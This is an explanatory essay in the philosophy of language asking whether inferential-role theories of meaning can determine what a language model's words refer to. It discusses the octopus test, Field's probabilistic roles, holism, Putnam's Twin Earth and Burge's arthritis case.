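# Can inferential-role theories of meaning settle what a language model's words refer to?

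## The question and the ideas it needs

A chatbot answering a question about cooking may write, "Water boils at 100 degrees." The sentence is true at normal air pressure because the word "water" stands for a liquid that boils at that temperature. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for *reference*, and they call the thing or kind the word's *referent*. Hardly anyone doubts that "water" refers to water when a cook says the sentence, although philosophers have long argued about why it does. Whether the word refers to water in the chatbot's answer is an open question. The language model behind the chatbot learned to use "water" largely from text, where the word appears near "ice", "thirst" and "kettle". What, if anything, makes the word in its answer refer to water?

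Inferential-role theories seem well suited to language models. They hold that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in, and language models are very good at connecting words with words. It is harder to say whether such connections can also settle what the words refer to, and answering that requires some groundwork.

### Meaning, reference and what gives a word its meaning

Two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet a person can understand both phrases without knowing that they refer to the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives another example, from W. V. Quine. Suppose "cordates" are animals with hearts, "renates" are animals with kidneys, and every animal with one has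 the other. The sentences "All cordates are cordates" and "All cordates are renates" then differ only by a swap of words with the same referent. Someone may believe the first, which is trivial, and have no opinion on the second, which is a claim about anatomy. So a list that paired every word with its referent would leave out part of what the words mean.

"Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, and the same sentence about John McCain is false. The obvious explanation is that the two names stand for different men. Without referents, it is hard to see how a sentence like the one about water could be true or false.

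What a word means is also distinct from what gives it that meaning. An anthropologist can describe a distant community's table manners, but describing the rules won't explain what about these people makes those rules, and not others, apply to them. The philosopher David Kaplan made the same point with Pig Latin, the children's code. It is a fact about meaning that "ohsnay" means snow in Pig Latin, but the reason it does is a matter of history or society. The study of such reasons is called *metasemantics*.

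The question about the chatbot is metasemantic. It is whether the model's word "water" has a referent that does not simply come from the reader and, if so, which facts about the model, its training or the people who wrote its texts determine that referent. The word's meaning in English is not in dispute. A monkey that happened to type "Water boils at 100 degrees" would have typed a meaningful English sentence, and the outputs of language models obviously have meaning in that thin sense, as Millière and Buckner (2024) grant in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

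### How developers build a language model

Before a language model can process text, a program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The program for OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token then gets a *vector*, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The model itself is an enormous formula that takes the vectors for a stretch of text and gives, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that that token comes next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its *weights*, and the models that Millière and Buckner considered have between ten billion and a trillion of them.

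At the start, the weights are random and the predictions are no better than chance. Training runs the model on a piece of real text, such as "The cat is on the", and compares its probabilities with the token that came next, "mat". The usual measure of the error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over billions of steps.

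The vectors also change during training. "Age" and "epoch" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors move closer together, while the vector for "coffee" ends up far from both. A mechanism called self-attention lets the model use earlier tokens when processing each token, so it can process "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings". The trained model therefore contains a very detailed record of how words are used with other words.

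The error, however, is always the difference between the model's prediction and the actual token. Water itself is never measured, so if every text in the collection gave its boiling point as 40 degrees, the same procedure would push the model towards 40.

A model trained in this way continues text fluently but doesn't particularly favour true or useful answers, so developers tune it further. In the method that Millière and Buckner describe, people rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as helpfulness and honesty. A second model learns to predict those rankings as a score, and the developers then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a broadly similar process. The models were first trained on web pages, other datasets and text from other models, then tuned at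 length with the help of paid workers, whose tasks included choosing between answers. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this later phase, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. That matters for reference because the people who rank the answers know things about the world as well as about words.

Today's products also take in much more than text. The page for a current model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists reading detailed images, operating a computer and manipulating environments in robotics among its uses. A model that has only ever processed text is therefore not typical in 2026, but it is a useful test case because it isolates what links between words can do by themselves. If "water" refers to water when such a model uses it, then reference does not require input other than text. If it does not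 refer, the next question is which addition would change that, and why.

### The octopus test

The modern dispute about models began with the case of a system trained only on text, in a paper by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* distinguishes *form*, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from *meaning*, which links form to something outside language. It defines meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. Words also have a standing meaning that stays constant across uses, and on Bender and Koller's view this too must connect with things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn either connection,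 because its data contain only the expressions.

The argument uses a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies to A very well. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

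Small talk goes smoothly. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in reply to similarly worded messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller, that is because A alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for a way to make a weapon from some sticks, and O cannot help.

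Part of this is a prediction that O, lacking a grip on meaning, must sooner or later give wrong answers. That prediction has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the plea for help with a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots released only a few years later handle such pleas sensibly. Bender and Koller did consider whether a vast amount of text might be enough, and replied that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. But a system without understanding need not rely on memorising alone. Millière and Buckner argue that language models can repeat stretches of their training text and can also flexibly blend patterns from it into new answers.

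The claim about reference does not depend on that prediction. Even if O's advice about the bear had been excellent, one could still ask whether "stick" in O's messages referred to sticks. Bender and Koller say it would not, and their evidence is that O could not pick out the referent from a set of physical objects. Millière and Buckner use a distinction from the philosopher Diego Marconi that helps explain what O lacks. *Inferential* competence is the ability to work with words alone, by defining them, paraphrasing them and drawing conclusions from them. *Referential* competence is the ability to connect words with things, as in recognising a chair or fetching a hammer when asked. O has a good deal of inferential competence but no referential competence.

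Yet a speaker who cannot recognise a thing may still have a word for it. Most people can talk about tungsten, even though they could not pick it out from a tray of grey metals. So the octopus story establishes only that O lacks an ability. To establish that O's words also lack referents, one would need an account of what reference requires.

Bender and Koller limit their thesis to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a learner could pick up meaning from data that go beyond form. For example, collections of computer code look like pure text but contain unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs. A learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial access to what the code means. A model tuned on human feedback or trained with images is not strictly in the position of their octopus, which learns from form alone.

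Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, hold that a word's meaning, for both people and models, lies in how its inner representation relates to other representations and does not depend on external reference. This is an inferential-role theory, or a close relative of one.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

A word's *inferential role* is the pattern of inferences it takes part in: what supports its use, what follows from it and what it rules out. A simple example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* is "brother". Someone who grasps the word is ready to move from "x is a male sibling" to "x is a brother", and from there to "x has parents". (Theorists disagree about whether to count only links between words or also links to perception and action.) Now consider three claims:

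- A word's inferential role fixes its meaning.
- A word's meaning fixes its referent.
- Two speakers can share an inferential role for a word and yet refer to different things with it.

There are reasons to accept both claims. If inferential role fixes meaning, that would explain Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star. It would also explain why a person can accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does, since the two terms have the same referent but figure in different inferences. The claim that meaning fixes reference seems obvious. If it were false, a person could know exactly what "Water boils at 100 degrees" means, know every fact about every liquid, and still be unable to tell whether the sentence is true.

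The remaining claim rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical make-up. Imagine *twin models*, two language models with identical weights, one trained on text from Earth and the other on text from that planet. Given the same prompts and random choices, they will produce the same words and make the same inferences. If "water" refers to different liquids in the two models' outputs, their inferences do not explain the difference.

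Suppose that role fixes meaning and meaning fixes reference. If a word's role is *r*, then its meaning is *f*(*r*) for some function *f*, and its referent is *g*(*f*(*r*)) for some function *g*. The same *r* must then always give the same referent, which the case of the twins seems to refute. Putnam's own target was slightly different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, he attacked the pair of assumptions that a speaker's psychological state constitutes meaning and that meaning determines what a word applies to. He gave up the first and kept a modified form of the second. Replacing "psychological state" with "inferential role" gives the version of the puzzle that matters for language models.

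At least one of the claims must be dropped or revised, and there are many ways to do that. One can widen the role to include links to what speakers perceive and do, so that speakers surrounded by different liquids no longer share it. One can argue that only one part of the world matches the structure of a rich enough web of inferences, so that words with the same role also have the same referent. For words such as "and", "seven" and perhaps "wrong", there may be no second candidate for a twin to refer to, so the role alone might determine the referent.

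Two-factor theories hold that meaning consists of inferential role and a separate relation to the world. Defenders of narrow content say that twins share a kind of meaning, but that it determines a referent only in combination with the speaker's surroundings, much as "here" picks out different places for different speakers. The philosopher Robert Brandom explains reference through the inferences that people hold one another to in conversation, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

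On causal theories, a word refers to whatever lies at the start of a long chain of uses. A speaker or model that joins the chain may inherit the referent without being able to recognise it. On theories that appeal to training, function or copying, some process shaped the word's use, and the referent depends on what that process selected the use to track or on what it copied.

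## Inferential roles in people and in language models

Anyone who thinks that inferences give a word its meaning has to say which inferences count and what it takes to make one. Philosophers have given quite different answers, some of which apply more easily to language models than others.

### What goes into a role

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic theory of this kind. Sellars thought of speaking a language as making moves under rules, as in chess. Someone who sees a ripe tomato and says "That's red" makes a *language-entry* move. Inferring "It's coloured" from "That's red" is a move within language. A *language-departure* move leads from words to action, as when someone says "I'll pick it now" and then picks it. For Sellars, a word's meaning is its place in this system of moves.

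Sellars treated reference as distinct from inferential role. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport reviews the senses of "means" that Sellars distinguished. In "'Cheval' means horse", "means" gives a translation, which is the sense that inferential roles explain, since "cheval" does in French what "horse" does in English. Another sense is denotation, a relation between a word and objects, as when "round" denotes round things. Rapaport defends inferential-role theory but thinks denotation may be the one sense it cannot accommodate.

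Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves are. They could be the moves speakers *ought* to make, as Brandom holds, or those they are in fact disposed to make. Ned Block takes the second view in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). He defines an expression's role by its causes and effects in the reasoning and deciding that mediate between the senses and behaviour. A word's role is whatever it contributes to the roles of sentences. The definition deliberately excludes an expression's other causes and effects. Block compares this role with the culinary role of herring, which includes everything about herring that affects human dining or results from it, but not whether herring amuse penguins.

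Block's example is the symbol "→" in the head of someone who has stored "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". Roughly, the arrow means "if … then" if adding "Felix is a cat" makes the person tend to add "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" makes them tend to add "Felix is not a cat". The question whether Felix is an animal should also set off a search for "Felix is a cat". This account describes only how symbols affect one another. If it also relied on what the symbols mean, it would be circular, because it would explain meaning through inference and inference through meaning.

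Roles of this sort include nothing outside the body, so they are *narrow*. Gilbert Harman preferred *wide* roles, which include the things people see and handle. In the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he calls the label "nonsolipsistic" redundant, because a role must involve relations to things in the world. A text-only model receives and produces only text, so its words can have only narrow roles unless something outside the model contributes to them.

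### Field's definition in numbers

Hartry Field gave the theory a precise form in 1977, as Block reports. Field works with degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 for how confident a thinker is. P(A|C) is the thinker's confidence in sentence A on the supposition that sentence C is true. Two sentences A and B have the same role for a thinker if and only if

P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

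Take an animal glimpsed in a garden, and let A be "It's a groundhog" and B be "It's a woodchuck". These are two names for one species. Ben knows that, but Anna, who has heard both words, does not. Suppose they spread their confidence like this:

| Possibility | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both a groundhog and a woodchuck | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A groundhog only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A woodchuck only | 0.3 | 0 |
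| Neither | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Anna gives A and B the same probability, 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, yet for her they differ in role. If C is A itself, P(A|C) is 1, but P(B|C) is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because Anna could learn that the animal is a groundhog and still doubt that it is a woodchuck. For Ben, P(B|A) is 0.4/0.4 = 1. Every possibility to which Ben gives some probability makes both sentences true or both false, so they are equally probable for him given any C. The two words have the same referent for both people but share a role only for Ben, which illustrates Frege's point about the morning star.

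Oddly, the definition gives "two is even" and "Paris is in France" the same role for anyone who is certain of both, because both sentences keep a probability of 1 on any supposition that person thinks possible. To separate them, one has to define P(A|C) even where C has probability zero, such as "Paris has moved to Spain".

Block has a different worry, that adjusting degrees of belief cannot model how people come up with new hypotheses. Block also leaves open whether the probabilities should describe ideal or actual reasoning. Harman calculated that a thinker with thirty pieces of possible evidence would need about a billion (2³⁰) conditional probabilities, and nobody reasons that way. But if inferential roles follow actual reasoning, they may have to include the gambler's fallacy.

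Field's formula uses conditional probabilities that measure how confident someone is that one sentence is true, given another. Language models also produce conditional probabilities, but multiplying a model's next-token probabilities together gives the probability that a whole sentence comes next, so the formula can't be applied to them directly.

Suppose that after "The animal in the garden is a" a model gives "groundhog" a probability of 0.06 and "woodchuck" 0.02. This doesn't show that the model is three times as confident that the animal is a groundhog, since both words name the same animal and "groundhog" may just be more common. Continuations also compete for probability in a way that beliefs do not. Ben can be nearly certain of a thousand sentences at once, but if a thousand sentences are equally likely to come next, none can have a probability above 0.001. And while P(A|A) is always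 1, a good model gives a very low probability to repeating the sentence it has just read, because writers hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row.

A better approximation is to ask the model whether A is true, given C, and use the probability it assigns to "yes". This reduces the competition between wordings. But this probability is still a prediction about text, and it matches a degree of belief only if something else makes the model's answers express what it believes.

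### How many inferences count?

Field's definition compares two sentences for one thinker, but comparing one sentence across two thinkers is much harder. A gardener might be 80% confident that the lettuces will be gone by morning if the animal is a groundhog, while Anna is only 50% confident. If every such number counts, "groundhog" has different roles for the gardener and Anna. The same is true of nearly every word and any two people, since no two people have all the same beliefs. A word's role can also change for one person over time. Someone who learns that tigers can swim has changed the role of "tiger", and so, it seems, no longer means by the word what they meant yesterday.

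This is the problem of *holism*. The obvious solution is to count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning, but then we need a way to pick them out. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, they seem to differ in opinion, whereas if they differ over inferring "animal", they seem more to differ in what they mean by "tiger". The traditional explanation is that tigers are animals by definition, or *analytically*, while their being dangerous is a further fact. Quine argued that there is no good distinction of this kind. Block adds that even if there were, the inferences that hold by definition would be too few to distinguish some words. Without the inferences that are not a matter of definition, such as that cats can probably purr, "cat" and "dog" would have the same role.

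One reply is to require only that meanings be similar, not that they be the same. Block compares this to decision theory's move from believing or not believing to degrees of belief. Similar roles for "groundhog" may be enough for Anna and the gardener to communicate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a serious objection, which is that we can't count the inferences two people share without already knowing which inferences are the same. Two people may both infer "dangerous" from "tiger", but they share that inference only if they mean the same thing by "dangerous".

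Others keep sameness of meaning and look for a better way to choose which inferences fix it. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, mentions Christopher Peacocke's proposal to use inferences that people find *primitively compelling*, like the step from "p and q" to "p", and Paul Horwich's proposal to use the regularities that explain all the rest of a word's use. Block thinks such inferences could fix a word's narrow meaning without being true by definition, in which case Quine's attack would not apply to them. There is also an argument that everyone needs some version of the analytic-synthetic distinction. Swapping synonyms turns "All bachelors are unmarried men" into the logical truth "All unmarried men are unmarried men", so anyone who believes in synonyms is already committed to some analytic truths.

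Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related difficulty about phrases. The meaning of a phrase should come from the meanings of its parts. But someone may infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake" for reasons that have nothing to do with what they infer from "rattling" or "snake" alone. A theorist who counts only some inferences as part of meaning can leave this one out. A holist can include it in the roles of both words by defining a word's role as the pair of all inferences *to* sentences containing it and all inferences *from* them. This works, but it makes the roles enormous.

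Rapaport accepts holism. In his computer model of a mind, called Cassie, concepts are nodes in a network, and a node's meaning is its place in the whole network. Each of Cassie's beliefs therefore gains meaning as she acquires more beliefs. When another speaker, Oscar, says that something is round, Cassie understands him by mapping his word onto her own node for "round", even if their networks differ a great deal.

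Holism poses a serious problem for comparisons between a person and a model. No model shares all of anyone's inferences about water, so a strict holist has to say that no model means by "water" what any person means by it. This problem doesn't arise for twin models, which have identical weights and therefore share every inference. If their words still refer to different things, no decision about which inferences count toward meaning will explain the difference.

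### From a role to a referent

The inferential role of "water" is a pattern of inferences, but the word refers to a liquid. A theory therefore needs a *determination rule*, which specifies what a word refers to, given its role. Two such rules have been especially influential.

One rule for getting from roles to referents comes from Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. We join the sentences that give a group of words their roles into one long sentence, and replace the words with variables. For "water", "ice" and "steam", the result might be "people drink *x*, *x* turns into *y* when it gets cold enough, *y* floats on *x*, and *x* turns into *z* when it boils". The referents are whatever things make this sentence true as *x*, *y* and *z*. The clause about floating excludes many candidates, since most solids, including frozen alcohol, sink in their own liquid. If nothing fits perfectly, the referents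 are whatever things come close enough. So a community that wrongly thought water boiled at 40 degrees could still refer to water.

In this example "drink", "cold" and "float" keep their usual referents, and the rule depends heavily on them. Without such help, Newton's law *f* = *m* × *a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration, doesn't settle which word refers to mass and which to acceleration. Because the order of multiplication makes no difference, the law is just as true if "mass" stands for acceleration and "acceleration" for mass. Other sentences would rule out this swap, such as "a brick's mass stays the same as it falls". But those sentences contain more words, and for a model that starts with no referents, those words need referents too.

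Under Peacocke's rule, a word refers to whatever makes its primitively compelling inferences preserve truth, so that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The standard example is "and". People find it compelling to infer "p and q" from "p" and "q" together, so the whole must be true when both parts are true. They also find it compelling to infer "p" from "p and q", and likewise "q", so the whole must be false when either part is false. These inferences cover all four combinations of true and false, so only one function can be the referent of "and".

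The Ramsey and Lewis rule allows less error than Peacocke's because everything in the long sentence counts, so people who are badly wrong about a thing may fail to refer to it. Peacocke's rule requires only the chosen inferences to come out right. Speakers can be wrong about everything else, but the rule still faces the problem of choosing those inferences. Under both rules, reference depends on the world as well as the role, because something has to exist that fits the role. If two liquids in different places fit equally well, a rule has to specify whether the speaker's location matters.

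### Piantadosi and Hill on meaning in models

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply a role theory to language models in response to Bender and Koller. They argue that the octopus story wrongly assumes that words get their meaning from their referents. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, "aphid-sized accordion", which has none as far as anyone knows, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not have one. A treaty is also more than the paper it was printed on, since it remains valid after the paper burns.

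Piantadosi and Hill's best example is "postage stamp". A country might make its stamps of glass. Stamps might be microscopic or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so their knowledge of it can't be a list of referents. They know, roughly, that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone could see at once that one could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that relations between concepts are the essential part of meaning, and that having the right ones allows a person to work out the reference.

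That last step is plausible for stamps, because anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp. It is less obvious for water, because according to Putnam a liquid could do everything that water does in people's lives and still not be water. Stamps are an easy case, so the example shows only that some roles lead to referents.

Piantadosi and Hill call reference "just one (optional) aspect of a word's full conceptual role", relevant to some concepts and not to others, much as colour is. This position is milder than their title, but it raises a difficulty. If reference is part of the role of "water", then the role includes a relation to something outside the model, and studying how the model's inner states relate to each other cannot reveal all of it. If reference is not part of the role, the twin models have the same role for "water", and something else must explain any difference in what they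 refer to. Piantadosi and Hill also write that people revised their reference for "water" when they discovered that it was H₂O. Putnam would say that the word had referred to H₂O all along and that people revised their theory instead.

They treat whether a model has the right roles as an empirical question. The training data and the word-prediction task can't settle it, because neither shows how the model's internal states relate to one another. They cite several kinds of evidence that these relations resemble human ones, including similarities between models' vectors and people's judgements. They also explain why text might be enough to learn these relations. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, human reasoning produced the text, so a good enough learner might work back from the text to the reasoning.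 Their other example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It often leaves room for a zinc ion in exactly the right place, although its training data never included one.

The comparison with gravity is good but limited. The moon's path can help us choose between theories of gravity only if they predict different paths. Similarly, if two arrangements of the world would produce exactly the same text, no learner can tell from the text which one produced it.

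### Entailments hidden in text

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen turned part of this argument into a proof. They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Sentence *x* entails sentence *y* if *y* is true in every world where *x* is. An ideal model is one that has learned the probabilities of texts perfectly. They ask whether entailments, which concern truth, can be detected from those probabilities.

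The analysis begins with an unrealistically simple speaker, who says only sentences they believe, each with equal probability. If all text came from such speakers, *x* would entail *y* exactly when a speaker who had just said *x* was as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*. Formally, this condition is *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), where *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text starts with *x* and then *y*.

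A small example shows why. John has zero, one, two or three cats, with equal probability. The speaker knows the number and can say *x*, "John has at least two cats", say *y*, "John has at least one cat", or stop. At each step, the speaker chooses with equal probability among stopping and whichever sentences are true, so there is one option if John has no cats, two if he has one, and three if he has two or three. The sequence *xy* is possible only with two or three cats, so its probability is ¼ × (1/9 + 1/9) = 1/18. The sequence *xx* is possible in the same cases and has the same probability, so *x* entails *y*. In the other direction, the probability of *yx* is also 1/18, or about 0.056, but *yy* is also possible with one cat, so its probability is ¼ × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 17/144, or about 0.118. These probabilities differ, so *y* does not entail *x*.

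Real people don't talk like this, as Merrill and colleagues are quick to say. Their main theorem is about speakers who follow a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice and try to be informative without wasting words. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* if and only if

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares the chance of saying *y* next with the chance of stopping. After *y*, saying *y* again adds nothing, so the right-hand side reflects only the effort of saying it. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds nothing after *x* either, and the two sides match.

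The proof assumes that listeners take in everything the first time, so speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves. It also makes the strong assumption that the probabilities are known perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences would work for four-word sentences with about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A model might do better than counting, but the formula depends on the probability of *yy*, the same sentence twice in a row. Because such repeats are so rare, training does little to make a model's estimate of their probability accurate. In small experiments with artificial languages of seven utterances, Merrill and colleagues were able to use simple models to distinguish entailments from non-entailments at better than chance.

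In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill and Linzen, now with Zhaofeng Wu, Norihito Naka and Yoon Kim, tested a similar formula on real text. Using language models' probabilities, the formula identified entailments well above chance, though far from perfectly. But it worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. They attribute this to redundancy. People often state what they have already implied, for example when they explain something, and the original theory did not allow for this. So models do pick up traces of entailment from text, but the proof does not correctly describe how people leave those traces.

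Even at its strongest, the result concerns only relations between sentences. From the probabilities one can learn that every world where John has two cats is a world where he has one, but not which worlds those are. If we replace each world in the proof with a counterpart where cats are replaced by some other animal that John's language calls "cats", every probability stays the same. Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, that an ideal model encodes any relation of meaning, provided that a difference in meaning always makes some text more or less likely. That condition fails for twin models because, by stipulation, the difference between their two planets does not show up in the text.

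### How consistently models draw inferences

Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that nothing in the training of actual, as opposed to ideal, language models guarantees logical consistency. Training rewards a model for matching the text it sees, so its apparent logic is only as reliable as the regularities in that text.

Højer proposes two ways to measure this. The first is to reword a prompt without changing its logic and see how much the model's probabilities change. If swapping two premises lowers the probability of the right conclusion from 0.97 to 0.90, for instance, the model is sensitive to their order, which should make no difference. The second is to take a valid rule, such as inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p", and check that the model gives the conclusion a probability close to 1. This second measure makes sense only when the prompt asks for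 the conclusion. The work on entailment shows that writers often leave obvious conclusions unsaid, so a model that predicts text well should otherwise often give them a low probability.

Højer cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which models violated logical consistency, sometimes on quite simple problems. Those models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors. Højer also reports a 2025 finding by Stechly and colleagues that may matter more here. On some tasks, models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, even if the steps made no sense. The inferences a model writes down are therefore not always the ones that lead to its answer, and an inferential-role theorist has to specify which of the two the theory is about.

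The lack of a guarantee is no reason to deny that models have inferential roles, because people have no guarantee either, as the gambler's fallacy shows. But errors by people or models raise a problem that Block takes from Saul Kripke. Someone who writes "57 + 65 = 5" has probably made a mistake, but they might instead mean by "+" a function that agrees with addition everywhere except for these two numbers, in which case the answer is correct. A list of what a person or model writes is not enough to tell which. Checking whether they later correct the answer doesn't settle it, because the same question comes up about the corrections.

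### One vector for two kinds of bat

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models lack what meaning requires. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", they argue, her intentions determine whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. She has a separate concept for each, and what she says depends on which concept leads her to speak. They claim that a language model encodes "bat" in the same vector for both kinds of bat, and that nothing inside the model could therefore determine which kind the word refers to.

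This claim is true only of the vector that goes into the model. If it were true of the later vectors too, it would count against roles as well as intentions. "It's a mammal" follows from one sense of "bat" and "Someone made it" from the other, and it would be hard for a model with only one state for both senses to keep the inferences apart. But each layer changes the vector according to the words before it. Suppose the input vector is (1, 1) for "bat", (4, 0) for "cave" and (0, 4) for "cricket", and a layer adds half the vector of the earlier word. After "cave", "bat" becomes (3, 1), and after "cricket" it becomes (1, 3). Real models have far longer vectors and learn how much to add, but the principle is the same.

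There is also an argument that the later vectors must differ. A model computes its probabilities for the next word from the last layer's vector at the current word. If the most probable next word is "flew" after "In the cave, a bat" and "broke" after "On the cricket pitch, a bat", then the last-layer vectors for "bat" must differ, because the same vector would give the same probabilities. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means when a model answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Yet by the time the model gets to "bat", it has already processed "mammals" and "fly" in the question.

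Their objection is stronger when the context doesn't indicate which sense is meant. If a model produces "A bat is stuck in the window" with no prior context, its state at "bat" may not favour either sense, whereas Sita would normally have one in mind. Their more general point, that one can interpret any set of vectors in endlessly many ways, does not depend on ambiguity. Two vectors for "bat" are enough for two roles, but they do not by themselves connect either role with animals or with sport.

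Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer Piantadosi and Hill directly. A model might use "and" exactly as the rules for it require, but an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false", and nobody thinks the circuit means *and*. The pattern is a rule of inference, they say, only if the things it connects already express something that can be true or false. If so, Piantadosi and Hill have the order backwards, because a model's sentences would need content before the steps between them could count as inferences. A role theorist like Block will reply that a single circuit is too small a sample. On this view, something is a sentence that can be true or false because of its place in a very large system of such steps, and a language model has many more of them than a circuit does.

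## The Twin Earth argument applied to language models

Suppose role theorists like Block are right, and a language model's sentences have content because of their place in a very large system of inferences. It doesn't follow that the system settles what the words refer to. The best-known reason for doubt is Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. He devised it for people, but in some ways it works better for models.

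### Water, elms and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Some of its inhabitants even speak English. However, the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H₂O but a substance whose long and complicated chemical formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, and is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures.

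If a spaceship from Earth landed on Twin Earth today, its crew would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets. After testing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. A role theorist can accept this, because modern speakers on the two planets draw different inferences from "It's water". People on Earth, for example, infer "It contains hydrogen". So Putnam moves the story back to 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of. A typical speaker on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth could have shared every belief, feeling and inner monologue. Putnam holds that "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, as it did two centuries later.

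He bases this on how people explain such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "This is water" means, roughly, that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass. They also assume that the glass holds the stuff people around them usually call "water", and if it turns out to hold gin, they take the explanation back. It may take a lot of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. On this view, an English speaker of 1750 who came across XYZ might well have called it "water", but they would have been wrong.

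In Putnam's next example, only the speaker has to be ignorant, not the whole community. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" refers to elms, and his word "beech" refers to beeches. One might object that the two words don't have quite the same role for him, since he would infer "It isn't a beech" from "It's an elm". Putnam can answer with another Twin Earth, where the two words are switched. His double there has exactly the same thoughts and uses "elm" in the same inferences, but refers to beeches with it.

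Putnam explains this by a *division of linguistic labour*. People who wear gold rings need the word "gold", but they don't need to be able to recognise gold, because they can rely on others who can. He compares some words to hammers, which one person can use alone, and others to steamships, which take a crew. Other speakers account for the difference in reference in the elm case, but they can't in the water case, because nobody on either planet was an expert on water in 1750. There the difference comes from the liquid itself.

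Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the social side of the argument. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his fingers than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, but gives this belief up when his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same patient with the same bodily history and pains, hearing the same words, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to some other ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that in this community the patient lacks some, and probably all, of his beliefs about arthritis, because none of the words he knows there means arthritis.

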